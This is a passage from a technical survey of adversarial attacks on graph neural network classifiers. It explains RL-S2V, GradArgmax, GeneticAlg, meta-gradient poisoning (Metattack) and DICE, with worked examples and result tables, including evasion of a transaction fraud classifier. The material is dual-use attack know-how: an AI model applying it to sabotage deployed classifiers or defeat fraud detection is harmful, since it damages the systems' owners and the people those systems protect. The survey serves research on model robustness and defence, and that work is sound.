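Because the reward comes only at the end, the attacker has to work out which of the earlier changes contributed to it. Q-learning does this by estimating Q\*(s, a) for each state s and action a, which is the total reward the attacker will collect by taking action a now and making the best possible choices afterwards. An attacker who knew these values could always take the action with the highest one.

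The Bellman equation relates each Q-value to those of the next state:

Q\*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + γ × max over a′ of Q\*(s_(t+1), a′)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Dai and colleagues set γ to 1 because every episode is short and has a fixed length.

The five-node graph from the Nettack section illustrates the equation. Suppose the victim is the linear model with fixed weights, the attacker may flip only edges at t, and the budget is two flips. A loss above zero means the victim misclassifies t.

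| First flip | Loss after it | Best second flip | Final loss | Q-value of the first flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add t–x | −0.333 | Delete t–a | +0.090 | +1 |
| Add t–y | −0.333 | Delete t–a | +0.090 | +1 |
| Delete t–a | −1.000 | Add t–x or t–y | +0.090 | +1 |
| Add t–b | −1.000 | Add t–x or t–y | −0.555 | −1 |

Deleting t–a and adding t–b have the same immediate effect, so Nettack would rank them equally in the first round. Their Q-values differ because only the deletion can lead to a successful attack. Q-values help even more if the attacker sees only predicted classes. The victim still classifies t correctly after any of the four first flips, so the immediate prediction would give the attacker no reason to prefer one over another.

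The attacker starts with arbitrary estimates of the Q-values, tries actions, and after each one moves the estimate for that action towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If an episode adds t–x and then deletes t–a, the final +1 raises the estimate for deleting t–a when t–x is present. The next time the attacker adds t–x, the maximum over second flips includes that higher estimate, so the estimate for adding t–x rises too. Dai and colleagues also tried Advantage Actor-Critic, which trains a policy directly alongside an estimate of each state's value, but found Q-learning more stable.

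### Choosing an edge one endpoint at a time

The standard Cora graph has 2,708 nodes. An action is a pair of nodes, so there are 2,708², or about 7.3 million, pairs to score before every change. (This counts each edge in both directions, but scoring half as many would still be too slow.) RL-S2V instead chooses one endpoint at a time. It scores every node as the first endpoint u and picks the best, then scores every node as the second endpoint v given that u, for a total of about 5,400 scores.

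Each half of the choice has its own Q-function. For a budget of two flips, the Bellman equations become

Q₁,₁(s₁, u₁) = max over v₁ of Q₁,₂(s₁, u₁, v₁)

Q₁,₂(s₁, u₁, v₁) = max over u₂ of Q₂,₁(s₂, u₂)

Q₂,₁(s₂, u₂) = max over v₂ of Q₂,₂(s₂, u₂, v₂)

Q₂,₂(s₂, u₂, v₂) = r(G̃, c)

where the subscripts give the number of the flip and then the endpoint, and G̃ is the final graph. Choosing u₁ alone doesn't change the graph, so the state stays at s₁ until the attacker has chosen v₁ as well. The intermediate rewards are zero and drop out. A larger budget just adds more pairs of lines. (The paper also gives a compact version that has a misprint: it evaluates the next first endpoint in the old state s_t, when it should use s_(t+1), the graph after the flip.)

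If the Q-values were exact, choosing the best first endpoint u and then the best second endpoint v would still give the best edge overall, because the value of u is the value of the best edge at that node. But finding that value exactly would require scoring all the pairs again. RL-S2V saves time by training a network to estimate it, and a bad estimate can lead the attacker to choose a u with no useful edge.

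### One policy for many targets

A table of Q-values would be far too large, since every altered graph is a separate state. RL-S2V computes the values with a graph neural network called structure2vec, the "S2V" in its name. Each node v starts with a vector μ(v) of zeros, and the network updates all the vectors together for K rounds:

μ(v) ← ReLU( W₃ x(v) + W₄ Σ μ(u) ), summed over the neighbours u of v

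where x(v) contains the node's features and W₃ and W₄ are learned weights. Each further round brings in information from one step further away. To describe the state, RL-S2V adds up the vectors of the nodes within b steps of the target and attaches the target's own vector. A small network then takes the state and the vector of a candidate first endpoint and returns a single number, its Q-value. The network for second endpoints also takes the vector of the first endpoint. In principle each step needs its own pair of networks, 2m in all, but Dai and colleagues found that one pair was usually enough for every step.

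Some of the same researchers had combined structure2vec with Q-learning a year earlier. *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (2017) fed structure2vec vectors into a Q-function that built solutions to graph problems by adding one node at a time. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes RL-S2V as a variant of that method. The main addition is splitting the choice of an edge into choices of its two endpoints, which the earlier method didn't need because it chose nodes.

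The learned weights are shared across nodes, so they can score the surroundings of any target, even in a graph that wasn't used in training. Dai and colleagues used this to train a single pair of Q-functions on many targets at once, maximising the average final reward. The victim's predictions are used only to compute the reward, so after training the attacker can choose edges for a new target from the graph and features alone, without querying the victim. This works only to the extent that the victim makes similar mistakes around different nodes.

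### GradArgmax and GeneticAlg

GradArgmax chooses which edges to flip using the gradient of the victim model's loss. At each step, it picks the permitted pair of nodes with the largest gradient in magnitude, adds an edge if the gradient is positive or deletes the edge if it is negative, and repeats on the altered graph. Like most gradient attacks on graphs, it has to consider every pair of nodes, so the computation grows with the square of the number of nodes.

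GeneticAlg needs no gradients. It keeps a population of 100 altered graphs, scores each by the victim's loss, and picks the best as parents. A child graph keeps all the edges its two parents share and a random selection of the edges only one of them has. Mutation then replaces an endpoint of some of the changed edges with another node. Ten rounds take roughly 1,000 queries for one target. The victim has to return its confidence, because the attacker can't use class labels alone to rank two graphs that both fail to fool it.

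### Counting connected components

Dai and colleagues first attacked a classifier of whole graphs. They generated 15,000 random graphs, each with one, two or three connected components (separate pieces with no edges between them), and trained a structure2vec model to predict the number of components. A simple traversal of a graph gives the true number of components, so they could reject any change that altered that number. The table shows the victim's accuracy in percent on 1,500 test graphs, for the smallest and largest graphs and for victims with two or five rounds of message passing.

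| Attack | 15–20 nodes, 2 rounds | 15–20 nodes, 5 rounds | 90–100 nodes, 2 rounds | 90–100 nodes, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| Random | 78.7 | 97.7 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| GradArgmax | 69.5 | 97.7 | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| GeneticAlg | 39.9 | 85.9 | 65.5 | 61.1 |
| RL-S2V, labels only | 42.9 | 91.3 | 66.1 | 64.7 |

A model that counts components almost perfectly can fail on more than half of the graphs after a tiny change. The exception is the five-round victim on small graphs, probably because five rounds are enough for information to cross most of a graph that size. GeneticAlg did slightly better than RL-S2V in all twelve tested combinations of graph size and rounds, but it also had access to the victim's confidence. Dai and colleagues attribute GradArgmax's weak results to the victim's last step, which adds up the vectors of all the nodes and so makes the slopes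 for different edges similar. On the largest graphs, though, GradArgmax came within about six points of RL-S2V.

The policy also transferred to 150 new graphs of 15–20 nodes. With no queries allowed, it cut the two-round victim's accuracy from 94.7% to 44.0%, about as low as on the graphs it had trained on. Random changes cut it only to 78.0%. Dai and colleagues concluded that the victim makes consistent mistakes. In one of their examples, adding a single edge between two nodes four steps apart in the same component changed the victim's count.

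The random attack in this experiment was a weak baseline, however. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, reran the smallest version of the task, with one edge change per graph as in the original. RL-S2V succeeded about as often as before, but random search became a very strong baseline when it could make up to 400 queries per graph instead of the original one. A graph with 20 nodes has only 190 pairs of nodes, so 400 random tries come close to trying every possible change. Wan and colleagues' method, which fits a simple statistical model to past queries to choose the next one, beat both and needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than RL-S2V.

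### Deleting one edge near a node

The node experiment is closer to the attacks in the rest of this field. Its victim was a GCN trained on Citeseer, Cora, Pubmed or Finance. Finance contains one day of transactions from an e-commerce company, with about 2.4 million nodes for buyers, sellers and credit cards. The model classifies the transactions as normal or abnormal. The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target but couldn't add any. The table gives the victim's percentage accuracy over all test nodes, including those it misclassified before the attack.

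| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nodes the attacker may query** | | | | |
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| GradArgmax | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| GeneticAlg | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| RL-S2V, labels only | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |
| **New nodes, no queries** | | | | |
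| None | 72.6 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 91.9 |
| Random deletion | 68.0 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| RL-S2V | 66.0 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 89.1 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.6 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 88.9 |

Exhaustive search tries every permitted deletion, so no attack under these rules can do better. On the Cora nodes that the attacker could query, it lowered the victim's accuracy by 10.3 points, compared with 9.8 for RL-S2V and 9.7 for GradArgmax. Dai and colleagues explain that GradArgmax does well here because a node's prediction involves no sum over the whole graph, which makes the gradients for useful edges easier to distinguish.

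These numbers can't be compared with Nettack's, which come from larger budgets, a freer choice of changes and retrained models. The GCN here keeps the weights it learned from the clean graph, so the experiment tests RL-S2V only as an evasion attack and doesn't show whether its deletions would still work if the GCN were retrained.

### What a single deletion can test

For the nodes it can query, the attacker can use a much simpler method than reinforcement learning: delete each nearby edge in turn, look at the predicted class and keep a deletion that works. This exhaustive search, shown in the table, needs no more information than RL-S2V does, and Dai and colleagues ran it even on Finance. The upper half of the table therefore shows that a GCN is vulnerable to an attacker who sees only the GCN's predicted labels, but not that the attacker needs Q-learning.

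Nor does the experiment test planning. With m = 1, the Bellman equations shrink to

Q₁,₁(s₁, u₁) = max over v₁ of Q₁,₂(s₁, u₁, v₁), with Q₁,₂(s₁, u₁, v₁) = r(G̃, c)

and there is no later change to prepare for. Learning Q₁,₂ is then ordinary supervised learning, in which a network predicts whether a given deletion will fool the victim. The case for Q-learning in the five-node graph, that a useless-looking flip can make the next one work, requires a budget of at least two. DeepRobust, a software library that adapts Dai and colleagues' code, likewise sets the number of changes to one by default and only deletes edges.

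Exhaustive search with two changes would cut accuracy to 60% or lower, but Dai and colleagues allowed only one because most nodes in these graphs have few edges, and removing two might change a node's correct class. This is a sensible concern about the attack's validity, but the limit leaves the sequential part of the method untested on node classification.

The results on new nodes are better evidence for learning, because an attacker without queries can't search. On Cora, the best possible deletions would cause 47 extra mistakes among the 500 new nodes. RL-S2V caused 26 and random deletion 9. On Finance, RL-S2V caused about 22 of a possible 24. The policy had learned something general about which edges the GCN relies on. But the new nodes belong to the same graph as the training targets, and the victim model is the same, so this is a fairly mild form of transfer. Random deletion was also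 the only baseline. A simple rule, such as deleting the edge to the neighbour with the most similar words, might have done as well.

RL-S2V did poorly in later tests with larger budgets. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, tested it with one and five edge changes. Against a GCN with 81.6% accuracy on Cora, one change lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points and five lowered it by about 6. With the same budgets, their own attack lowered it by about 16 and 35 points. Their attack also uses Q-learning, but it gives a reward after every change, based on how much the change distorts the target's neighbourhood. RL-S2V's single reward at the end may therefore be part of its problem, although the two methods differ in other ways. On Pubmed, RL-S2V didn't finish within ten hours when allowed more than one change.

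*A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (2019), which borrows RL-S2V's split into endpoints, reported that RL-S2V took 223 seconds per node on Citeseer, compared with 13 for the paper's own attack. It also lists RL-S2V as lowering a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 5.2 points, from 80.2%. Both accuracy figures exactly match Dai and colleagues' own results for new nodes, so they probably come from the original paper and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

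### Dropping edges during training

Dai and colleagues also tried a defence that needed little computation. At each training step they removed random edges from the whole graph and recomputed the mixing weights in Â, so that the GCN would depend less on any single edge. They called this adversarial training, although no attack selected the deleted edges.

On Cora, the victim's accuracy under RL-S2V rose from 71.2% to 72.8%, and its accuracy without an attack rose from 81.0% to 81.7%, so the damage from the attack shrank by 0.9 points, from 9.8 to 8.9. The damage shrank by 1.5 points on Citeseer and by about half a point on Pubmed and Finance. One point on Cora is ten test nodes, and some of the improvement could be chance variation between training runs. Random deletions also prepare a model poorly for this attack. On the undefended Cora model, a random deletion near the target lowered accuracy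 by 2.5 points, about a quarter of the drop RL-S2V caused.

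## 2019: poisoning the whole graph with meta-gradients

Nettack plans its changes with fixed model weights, so it can't find flips that do damage by disrupting the victim model's training. Zügner and Günnemann designed a global poisoning attack that looks for such flips. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in May 2019 and described it as the first poisoning attack on a node classifier's overall accuracy. Later papers usually call it Metattack.

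The setting is gray-box, and the attacker doesn't know what kind of model the victim is. The surrogate is again Nettack's linear GCN, but with the softmax kept.

### The graph as a hyperparameter

A hyperparameter is a setting that training doesn't change, such as the size of each training step. One way to tune it is to compute a meta-gradient, which measures how the model's final loss would have changed if the setting had been slightly different. This requires differentiating through the whole training run. Zügner and Günnemann treated the adjacency matrix A as the hyperparameter and used its meta-gradient to make the trained model worse. Earlier researchers had poisoned simple linear classifiers this way, but had little success with deep networks.

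Suppose the surrogate trains by plain gradient descent with step size α:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α × ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A)

Every step uses A, so after T steps the weights θ_T depend on all the edges. If L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise and f is the model's output, the chain rule gives

dL/dA = ∂L/∂f × ( ∂f/∂A + ∂f/∂θ_T × dθ_T/dA )

Here ∂f/∂A is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay as they are, and ∂f/∂θ_T × dθ_T/dA is its effect through training. To find dθ_T/dA, the attacker differentiates the training rule one step at a time:

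dθ_(t+1)/dA = dθ_t/dA − α × d/dA [ ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A) ]

This is called unrolling the training run. In practice, software records all T steps and then works backwards through them.

### One training step by hand

A minimal example has one edge, one weight and one training step. The prediction is aw, where a is the edge's strength and w is the weight. The right answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(aw − 1)². The weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the edge exists, so a = 1.

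The slope of the loss with respect to w is a(aw − 1), which equals −a when w is 0. One training step therefore gives

w₁ = 0 − 0.5 × (−a) = 0.5a

After training, the prediction is a × w₁ = 0.5a² and the loss is ½(0.5a² − 1)². Its slope with respect to a is a(0.5a² − 1), or −0.5 at a = 1. If the attacker treats the trained weight as a fixed 0.5, the loss becomes ½(0.5a − 1)² and the slope at a = 1 is only −0.25, because this leaves out the half of the edge's effect that comes from its influence on the trained weight.

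For other nodes, the share can be larger. Suppose another unlabelled node has prediction w and correct answer 1. The edge doesn't directly affect that prediction, so the slope is zero when the weight is fixed. But training sets w to 0.5a, which makes the loss on this node ½(0.5a − 1)² and the meta-gradient −0.25. The table compares these slopes with what happens if the attacker deletes the edge before the model trains.

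| Loss measured on | Meta-gradient | Gradient with the trained weight fixed | Actual rise in loss after deletion and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled node | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| The unlabelled node | −0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |

A negative slope means that weakening the edge raises the loss. The meta-gradient predicts rises of 0.5 and 0.25, which are the wrong sizes, because a slope can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a whole edge. But unlike the fixed-weight gradient, it reflects the harm to the unlabelled node.

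In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) treated dθ_T/dA as a constant because it comes from the training loss. They dropped it and concluded that the attack follows much the same patterns as Nettack. In the example, dropping this term removes half of the gradient for the labelled node and all of it for the unlabelled one.

### From gradient to flip

Subtracting a little of the gradient from A, as in ordinary training, would produce a graph full of fractional edges. Zügner and Günnemann therefore used the gradient only to rank whole flips. Their main version works as follows:

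1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and record its predicted classes for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Reset the surrogate to random weights and train it for T steps on the current graph, using only the true labels of the labelled nodes.
3. Compute the loss on the unlabelled nodes against the classes recorded in step 1, and differentiate it through the training run with respect to every entry of A.
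4. Multiply each entry's meta-gradient by (1 − 2a_uv), where a_uv is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Make the permitted flip with the highest score, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The multiplication in step 4 accounts for the direction of the flip. It keeps the gradient's sign for an absent edge, which can only go from 0 to 1, and reverses it for an existing edge, which can only go from 1 to 0. In the one-step example, the labelled node's gradient of −0.5 becomes a score of +0.5, and the attacker deletes the edge.

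The formulas in the paper's main text have a sign error. They define the attacker's loss as minus the classification loss, to be minimised, but still choose the flip with the highest score. Taken literally, they would choose the flip that helps the victim most. The pseudocode in the appendix uses the classification loss without the minus sign, which gives the correct rule used in the steps above. Choosing by the size of the gradient alone would also be wrong, because the largest gradient may belong to an absent edge that would lower the classification loss if added.

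A flip is allowed if it passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without edges. In an experiment on Citeseer, dropping the degree test made little difference to the damage.

This procedure takes far less computation than testing flips one by one. On Cora-ML, a single training run scores all 3.9 million possible flips, and using a budget of 5% of the edges takes 399 runs. However, every score is an estimate, and the search is greedy, like Nettack's.

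### Which loss to raise

The attacker doesn't know the labels of the unlabelled nodes, so it can't compute the true loss on them. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model that fits its training data badly will probably do badly on other nodes too. A low training loss doesn't guarantee good predictions, though, since an overfitted model can still fail on new nodes. Meta-Self, the version in the steps above, uses self-training, which treats the surrogate's predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their true labels.

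Some of those predictions are wrong. An ordinary GCN misclassifies about one in six unlabelled nodes on the clean Cora-ML graph, and the surrogate presumably has a similar error rate. To measure how much these errors affect the attack, Zügner and Günnemann also ran it with the true labels of all the unlabelled nodes, which no real attacker would have.

### Time, memory and cheaper gradients

Each flip takes on the order of T × N² time, where N is the number of nodes, because every training step involves every possible edge. Memory use is on the order of N² + T × |θ|, where |θ| is the number of weights, because the attacker must store the weights from every step.

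The simplest shortcut is to treat the trained weights as fixed, ignoring how they depend on the edges. Zügner and Günnemann called this the first-order attack. It gives −0.25 for the labelled node in the one-step example.

Their other approximation adds up fixed-weight gradients from the whole training run instead of using only the last:

dL/dA ≈ Σ over t of [ λ × ∇_A L_train(θ_t, A) + (1 − λ) × ∇_A L_self(θ_t, A) ]

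L_self is the loss on the self-training labels. With λ = 1 the sum uses only the labelled nodes (A-Meta-Train), with λ = 0 only the self-training labels (A-Meta-Self), and with λ = 0.5 both equally (A-Meta-Both). The formula adapts a shortcut from meta-learning and is not derived directly from the true meta-gradient. Intuitively, it finds edges that tended to raise the loss at many points during training. It needs no second derivatives and no stored history of weights.

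Neither shortcut removes the N² term. Pubmed has 19,717 nodes, so its adjacency matrix has about 389 million entries. At four bytes per entry, one copy of the matrix takes nearly 1.6 gigabytes, and the gradient takes as much again. Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card, though they suggested that an attacker could handle larger graphs by discarding unpromising node pairs in advance.

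They attacked Pubmed with A-Meta-Self and only 30 training steps. Changing 5% of the edges raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%. The size limit still affects how researchers test defences. The defence paper *RGDM* (November 2026) uses Meta-Self on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs, but A-Meta-Self on Pubmed.

### DICE, a baseline with every label

The main baseline, DICE, came from research on privacy. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* to help a group of people avoid notice by software that searches networks for communities, which are groups with many links inside and few links outside. In DICE, short for "Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally", members remove some of their links to each other and add links to outsiders. They don't need to know anything about the wider network, and on Facebook they only have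 to unfriend people and send friend requests. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses DICE as a baseline for hiding communities.

Zügner and Günnemann turned DICE into an attack on node classification by replacing communities with classes. For each flip, they chose at random whether to delete an edge between two nodes of the same class or add one between nodes of different classes. This requires the true class of every node, including the test nodes, so DICE uses more information than Meta-Self, but it has no method for finding the most harmful flips.

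They also adapted Nettack, which wasn't designed for global attacks, by picking a random unlabelled node as its target before each flip. This took on the order of N³ time, and with a 5% budget it finished within three days only on Citeseer, the sparsest of the three graphs.

### Results with 5% of the edges changed

The experiments used Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, with 10% of the nodes labelled. For each of five random splits, Zügner and Günnemann ran the attacks with 100 training steps per flip, then trained each victim model ten times on the altered graph. The victims were a GCN, Column Network and DeepWalk, the same three as in the Nettack experiments. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that the GCN and DeepWalk misclassified, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

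| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs | DeepWalk, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Citeseer | DeepWalk, PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 | 20.3 | 34.8 | 5.3 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 | 22.8 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 7.9 |
| Nettack, random targets | – | 31.9 | – | – | 41.2 | – |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 5.8 |
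| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 28.5 | 34.4 | 21.5 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 36.0 | 14.5 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Meta-gradient with true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 52.3 |

Meta-Self damaged the GCN more than any other attack that a real attacker could run. On Cora-ML it raised the error by 7.9 points, or about 200 more mistakes from 399 flips. DICE raised it by only 1.4 points with the same budget and better information, so weakening homophily at random doesn't explain the result. Column Network was more robust. Its error under Meta-Self rose from 17.3% to 20.3% on Cora-ML, from 28.3% to 32.2% on Citeseer and from 7.6% to 17.9% on PolBlogs.

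The first-order attack leaves out the training term. It retrains the surrogate after every flip, as Meta-Self does, but holds the weights fixed when it computes the gradient. Without that term, the attack raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML by only 0.6 points and had no measurable effect on Citeseer.

DeepWalk's results are less consistent, which isn't surprising for a model that ignores features and labels when it learns its embeddings. On Citeseer, Meta-Self had no effect on it, while DICE raised its error by more than four points. On PolBlogs, Meta-Self pushed its error to 59%, which is worse than guessing between two classes, possibly because the flips linked labelled blogs to the opposing political camp. DeepWalk would then place those blogs among their opponents, and the classifier trained on the embeddings would learn some of the labels the wrong way round.

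Small gaps between the variants probably don't mean much, because Zügner and Günnemann reported the GCN's error under A-Meta-Both on Cora-ML as 20.7% in one table and 22.5% in another. That difference is larger than either figure's stated margin of error.

### Larger budgets, true labels and shorter training

The ranking of the variants changes with the budget. With 1% of the edges changed, Meta-Self barely affected the GCN on the citation graphs, where the GCN's error was 17.0% on Cora-ML and 29.2% on Citeseer, but it raised the error on PolBlogs to 11.4%. With 10% changed, the results were as follows.

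| Attack, 10% of edges | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 19.5 | 29.7 | 14.4 |
| Meta-Train | 37.3 | 31.8 | 28.7 |
| Meta-Self | 34.5 | 38.6 | 26.1 |
| Meta-gradient with true labels | 34.8 | 40.1 | 28.9 |

Meta-Train overtook Meta-Self on Cora-ML and PolBlogs. *RGDM* calls Meta-Self the most destructive version and tests only that one on these graphs. This choice is reasonable at 5% but could understate the threat at 10%.

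Replacing the self-training labels with the true ones helped surprisingly little. It made the attack weaker on Cora-ML at 5% and only slightly stronger there at 10%. A likely reason is the cross-entropy loss, which has a weakness that Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, analysed. If the model gives a node's correct class the probability q, the size of that node's contribution to the gradient is

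2 × (1 − q)

A node that the model confidently misclassifies (q = 0.01) contributes 1.98, while a borderline node (q = 0.5) contributes 1. The attack therefore uses flips on nodes that are already misclassified. With the true labels, these include the surrogate's mistakes on the clean graph from the start. With self-training labels, every node initially counts as correct, so the attack wastes fewer of its early flips.

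The length of the surrogate's training also matters, but its effect varies by dataset. Using 10 training steps instead of 100 made Meta-Self at 5% stronger on Cora-ML, where the GCN's error rose from 24.5% to 29.7%. It made the attack weaker on Citeseer, where the error fell from 34.6% to 29.9%, and on PolBlogs, where it fell from 22.5% to 17.4%. An attacker can still do substantial damage with 10 steps, which raised every victim's error above its level on the clean graph. Zügner and Günnemann wrote that using only 10 steps "can significantly hurt the performance", without specifying whether they meant the attack's performance or the victims'. Their results support the statement throughout if they meant the victims', but only on Citeseer and PolBlogs if they meant the attack's.

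Letting the attack change features (words) as well as edges didn't help. On Citeseer with a 10% budget, the GCN's error was 37.2% with both and 38.6% with edges alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but it would fit the attack's scores being rough estimates, because an attacker who scored every option correctly should never do worse with more options.

### Swapping the weights and the graphs

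A retrained victim could fail because it learned bad weights or because it makes its predictions on a bad graph. To separate these causes, Zügner and Günnemann trained one model on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, about 2,000 flips. They tested both sets of weights on both graphs. The table shows the accuracy of each combination.

| Graph used for prediction | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the attacked graph |
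|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 52% |
| Attacked | 83% | 49% |

Swapping the clean graph for the altered one lowers accuracy by two or three points, while swapping the clean weights for the poisoned ones lowers it by about 33. Nearly all the damage is therefore in what the model learned. The 2,000 altered edges would barely affect a model trained before the attack, so they would make a very poor evasion attack, unlike the flips in Nettack's direct attacks. An owner who discovers the attack can't repair the model just by restoring the original graph and has to retrain it. Zügner and Günnemann stressed on their conference poster that the poisoned model fails on clean data too.

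The attack tends to flip links at labelled nodes, which helps to explain the result. In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) split the meta-gradient into its direct and training terms and traced this pattern to the training term, since only labelled nodes enter the training loss. On Citeseer with 5% of the edges changed, an average of 182 of the 182.5 flips touched a labelled node. When they fixed the surrogate's weights, the flips spread out more. If the attack behaves the same way on Cora-ML, most test nodes keep their original links, and weights learned from the clean graph still classify them correctly. But 2,000 flips come to about seven for each of the 281 labelled nodes, which had fewer than six links each on average. A model trained on the poisoned graph therefore learns from examples surrounded by the wrong neighbours.

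The swap was tested on only one graph, with five times the budget of the main results. At 5%, the share of the damage caused by bad weights rather than the bad graph could be different, though the weak first-order results suggest that the attack still works mainly through training.

### Worse than ignoring the graph

Zügner and Günnemann also compared the GCN and Column Network on Citeseer with logistic regression, a linear classifier that used only the words in each paper. Both networks were more accurate than logistic regression on the clean graph. After Meta-Self had changed 5% of the edges, they were less accurate, so an owner who suspected such an attack would have done better to discard the edges.

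However, the edges added little accuracy in this experiment even before the attack. Logistic regression, which ignores the edges, scored between the attacked Column Network's 67.8% and the clean GCN's 71.5%, so the GCN's original advantage over it was less than four points. Kipf and Welling found a gap of about 24 points on the full Citeseer graph, with fewer labelled papers and a different word-only model. If the GCN started with an advantage that large, an attack would have to do far more damage before ignoring the graph became the better choice.

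### Attacking from part of the graph

In another test, the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes in Cora-ML or Citeseer. Zügner and Günnemann started from the labelled nodes, added randomly chosen neighbours until the subgraph reached that size, ran the attack on it with 10% changes, and copied the flips to the full graph.

They concluded that the attack consistently raised the error, but the effect was much smaller than with full knowledge. On Cora-ML the GCN's error reached 21.2%, compared with 34.5% for Meta-Self with full knowledge. On Citeseer it was 28.7%, indistinguishable from the 28.5% without an attack, although Column Network's error rose by about three points. The approximate version raised the GCN's error on Citeseer to 30.9%. The attack may have been weaker partly because of its budget, which would also have been smaller if the 10% referred to the edges in the visible piece.

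The attacker also kept an advantage in this test, because the visible part of the graph contained every labelled node. Those nodes matter most because the attack works mainly through training. An attacker who saw a random 30% of the graph would miss most of the labelled nodes.

### The same attack in 2026

Researchers have since applied the method to other tasks. For example, *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients against models that predict missing edges. For node classification, Peng and Xu repeated the 2019 attacks with 5% of the edges changed and 10% of the nodes labelled, and compared them with MetaDist, their own successor to those attacks. The table shows their accuracy figures for a GCN, converted to error rates.

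| Attack, 5% of edges | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 27.9 | 4.8 |
| DICE | 15.5 | 28.4 | 11.0 |
| Meta-Train | 17.6 | 30.6 | 12.3 |
| Meta-Self | 19.4 | 31.7 | 22.4 |
| MetaDist | 26.2 | 42.5 | 31.9 |

The 2019 attacks rank in the same order as in the original experiments, but Meta-Self did somewhat less damage on the citation graphs and slightly more on PolBlogs. On Cora-ML, it added 5.0 points of error instead of 7.9. It transferred less well to a graph attention network, a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. That model's accuracy on Citeseer fell from 73.3% to 73.1%.

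MetaDist keeps the meta-gradient but changes the attacker's objective. It first trains a surrogate, the "teacher", on the clean graph and uses its class probabilities in place of fixed labels. The attack then looks for flips that make the predictions of a second surrogate, trained on the altered graph, differ as much as possible from the teacher's. It measures this difference with reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has almost no gradient for nodes that the second surrogate already misclassifies with high confidence, so more of the budget goes to borderline nodes.

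Peng and Xu also argue that self-training labels become outdated as the graph changes, so MetaDist adjusts the teacher slightly before each flip. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the new loss. Removing the adjustable teacher lowered the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 26.2% to 23.7%, while using the ordinary form of the divergence, which keeps targeting already misclassified nodes much as cross-entropy does, lowered it to 21.4%. Outdated labels also can't explain why Meta-Train beat Meta-Self on Cora-ML at 10%, because the version with true labels, which don't become outdated, also did worse than Meta-Train.

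## What each attack needs from the labels, and attacks that need none

Peng and Xu's point about outdated self-training labels concerns the loss an attack tries to raise. An attacker may also need labels to train a surrogate and to define what counts as an error.

Nettack and the meta-gradient attack both train a surrogate model on the labelled nodes. Nettack also needs a class for its target, but Zügner and colleagues allow a predicted class instead of the true one, so the surrogate can provide it. The meta-gradient attack raises the loss on either the known labels or predicted ones. RL-S2V has no surrogate, and Dai and colleagues use labels only to define an error on the nodes the attacker trains on.

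| Attack | Labels of training nodes | Label of the target | Labels of other nodes | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Yes | True or predicted class | No | None |
| RL-S2V | No | Yes, for practice targets | No | Many during practice, none for new targets |
| Meta-gradient attack | Yes | No single target | No, predictions replace them | None |

Using a predicted class instead of the true label slightly changes an attack's goal. The attack then tries to change the prediction even if it was wrong, so it could correct the model's mistake. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counts an attack as supervised if it uses true labels or a model's predictions in their place. By that definition, all three attacks are supervised.

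### Attacking DeepWalk through its own loss

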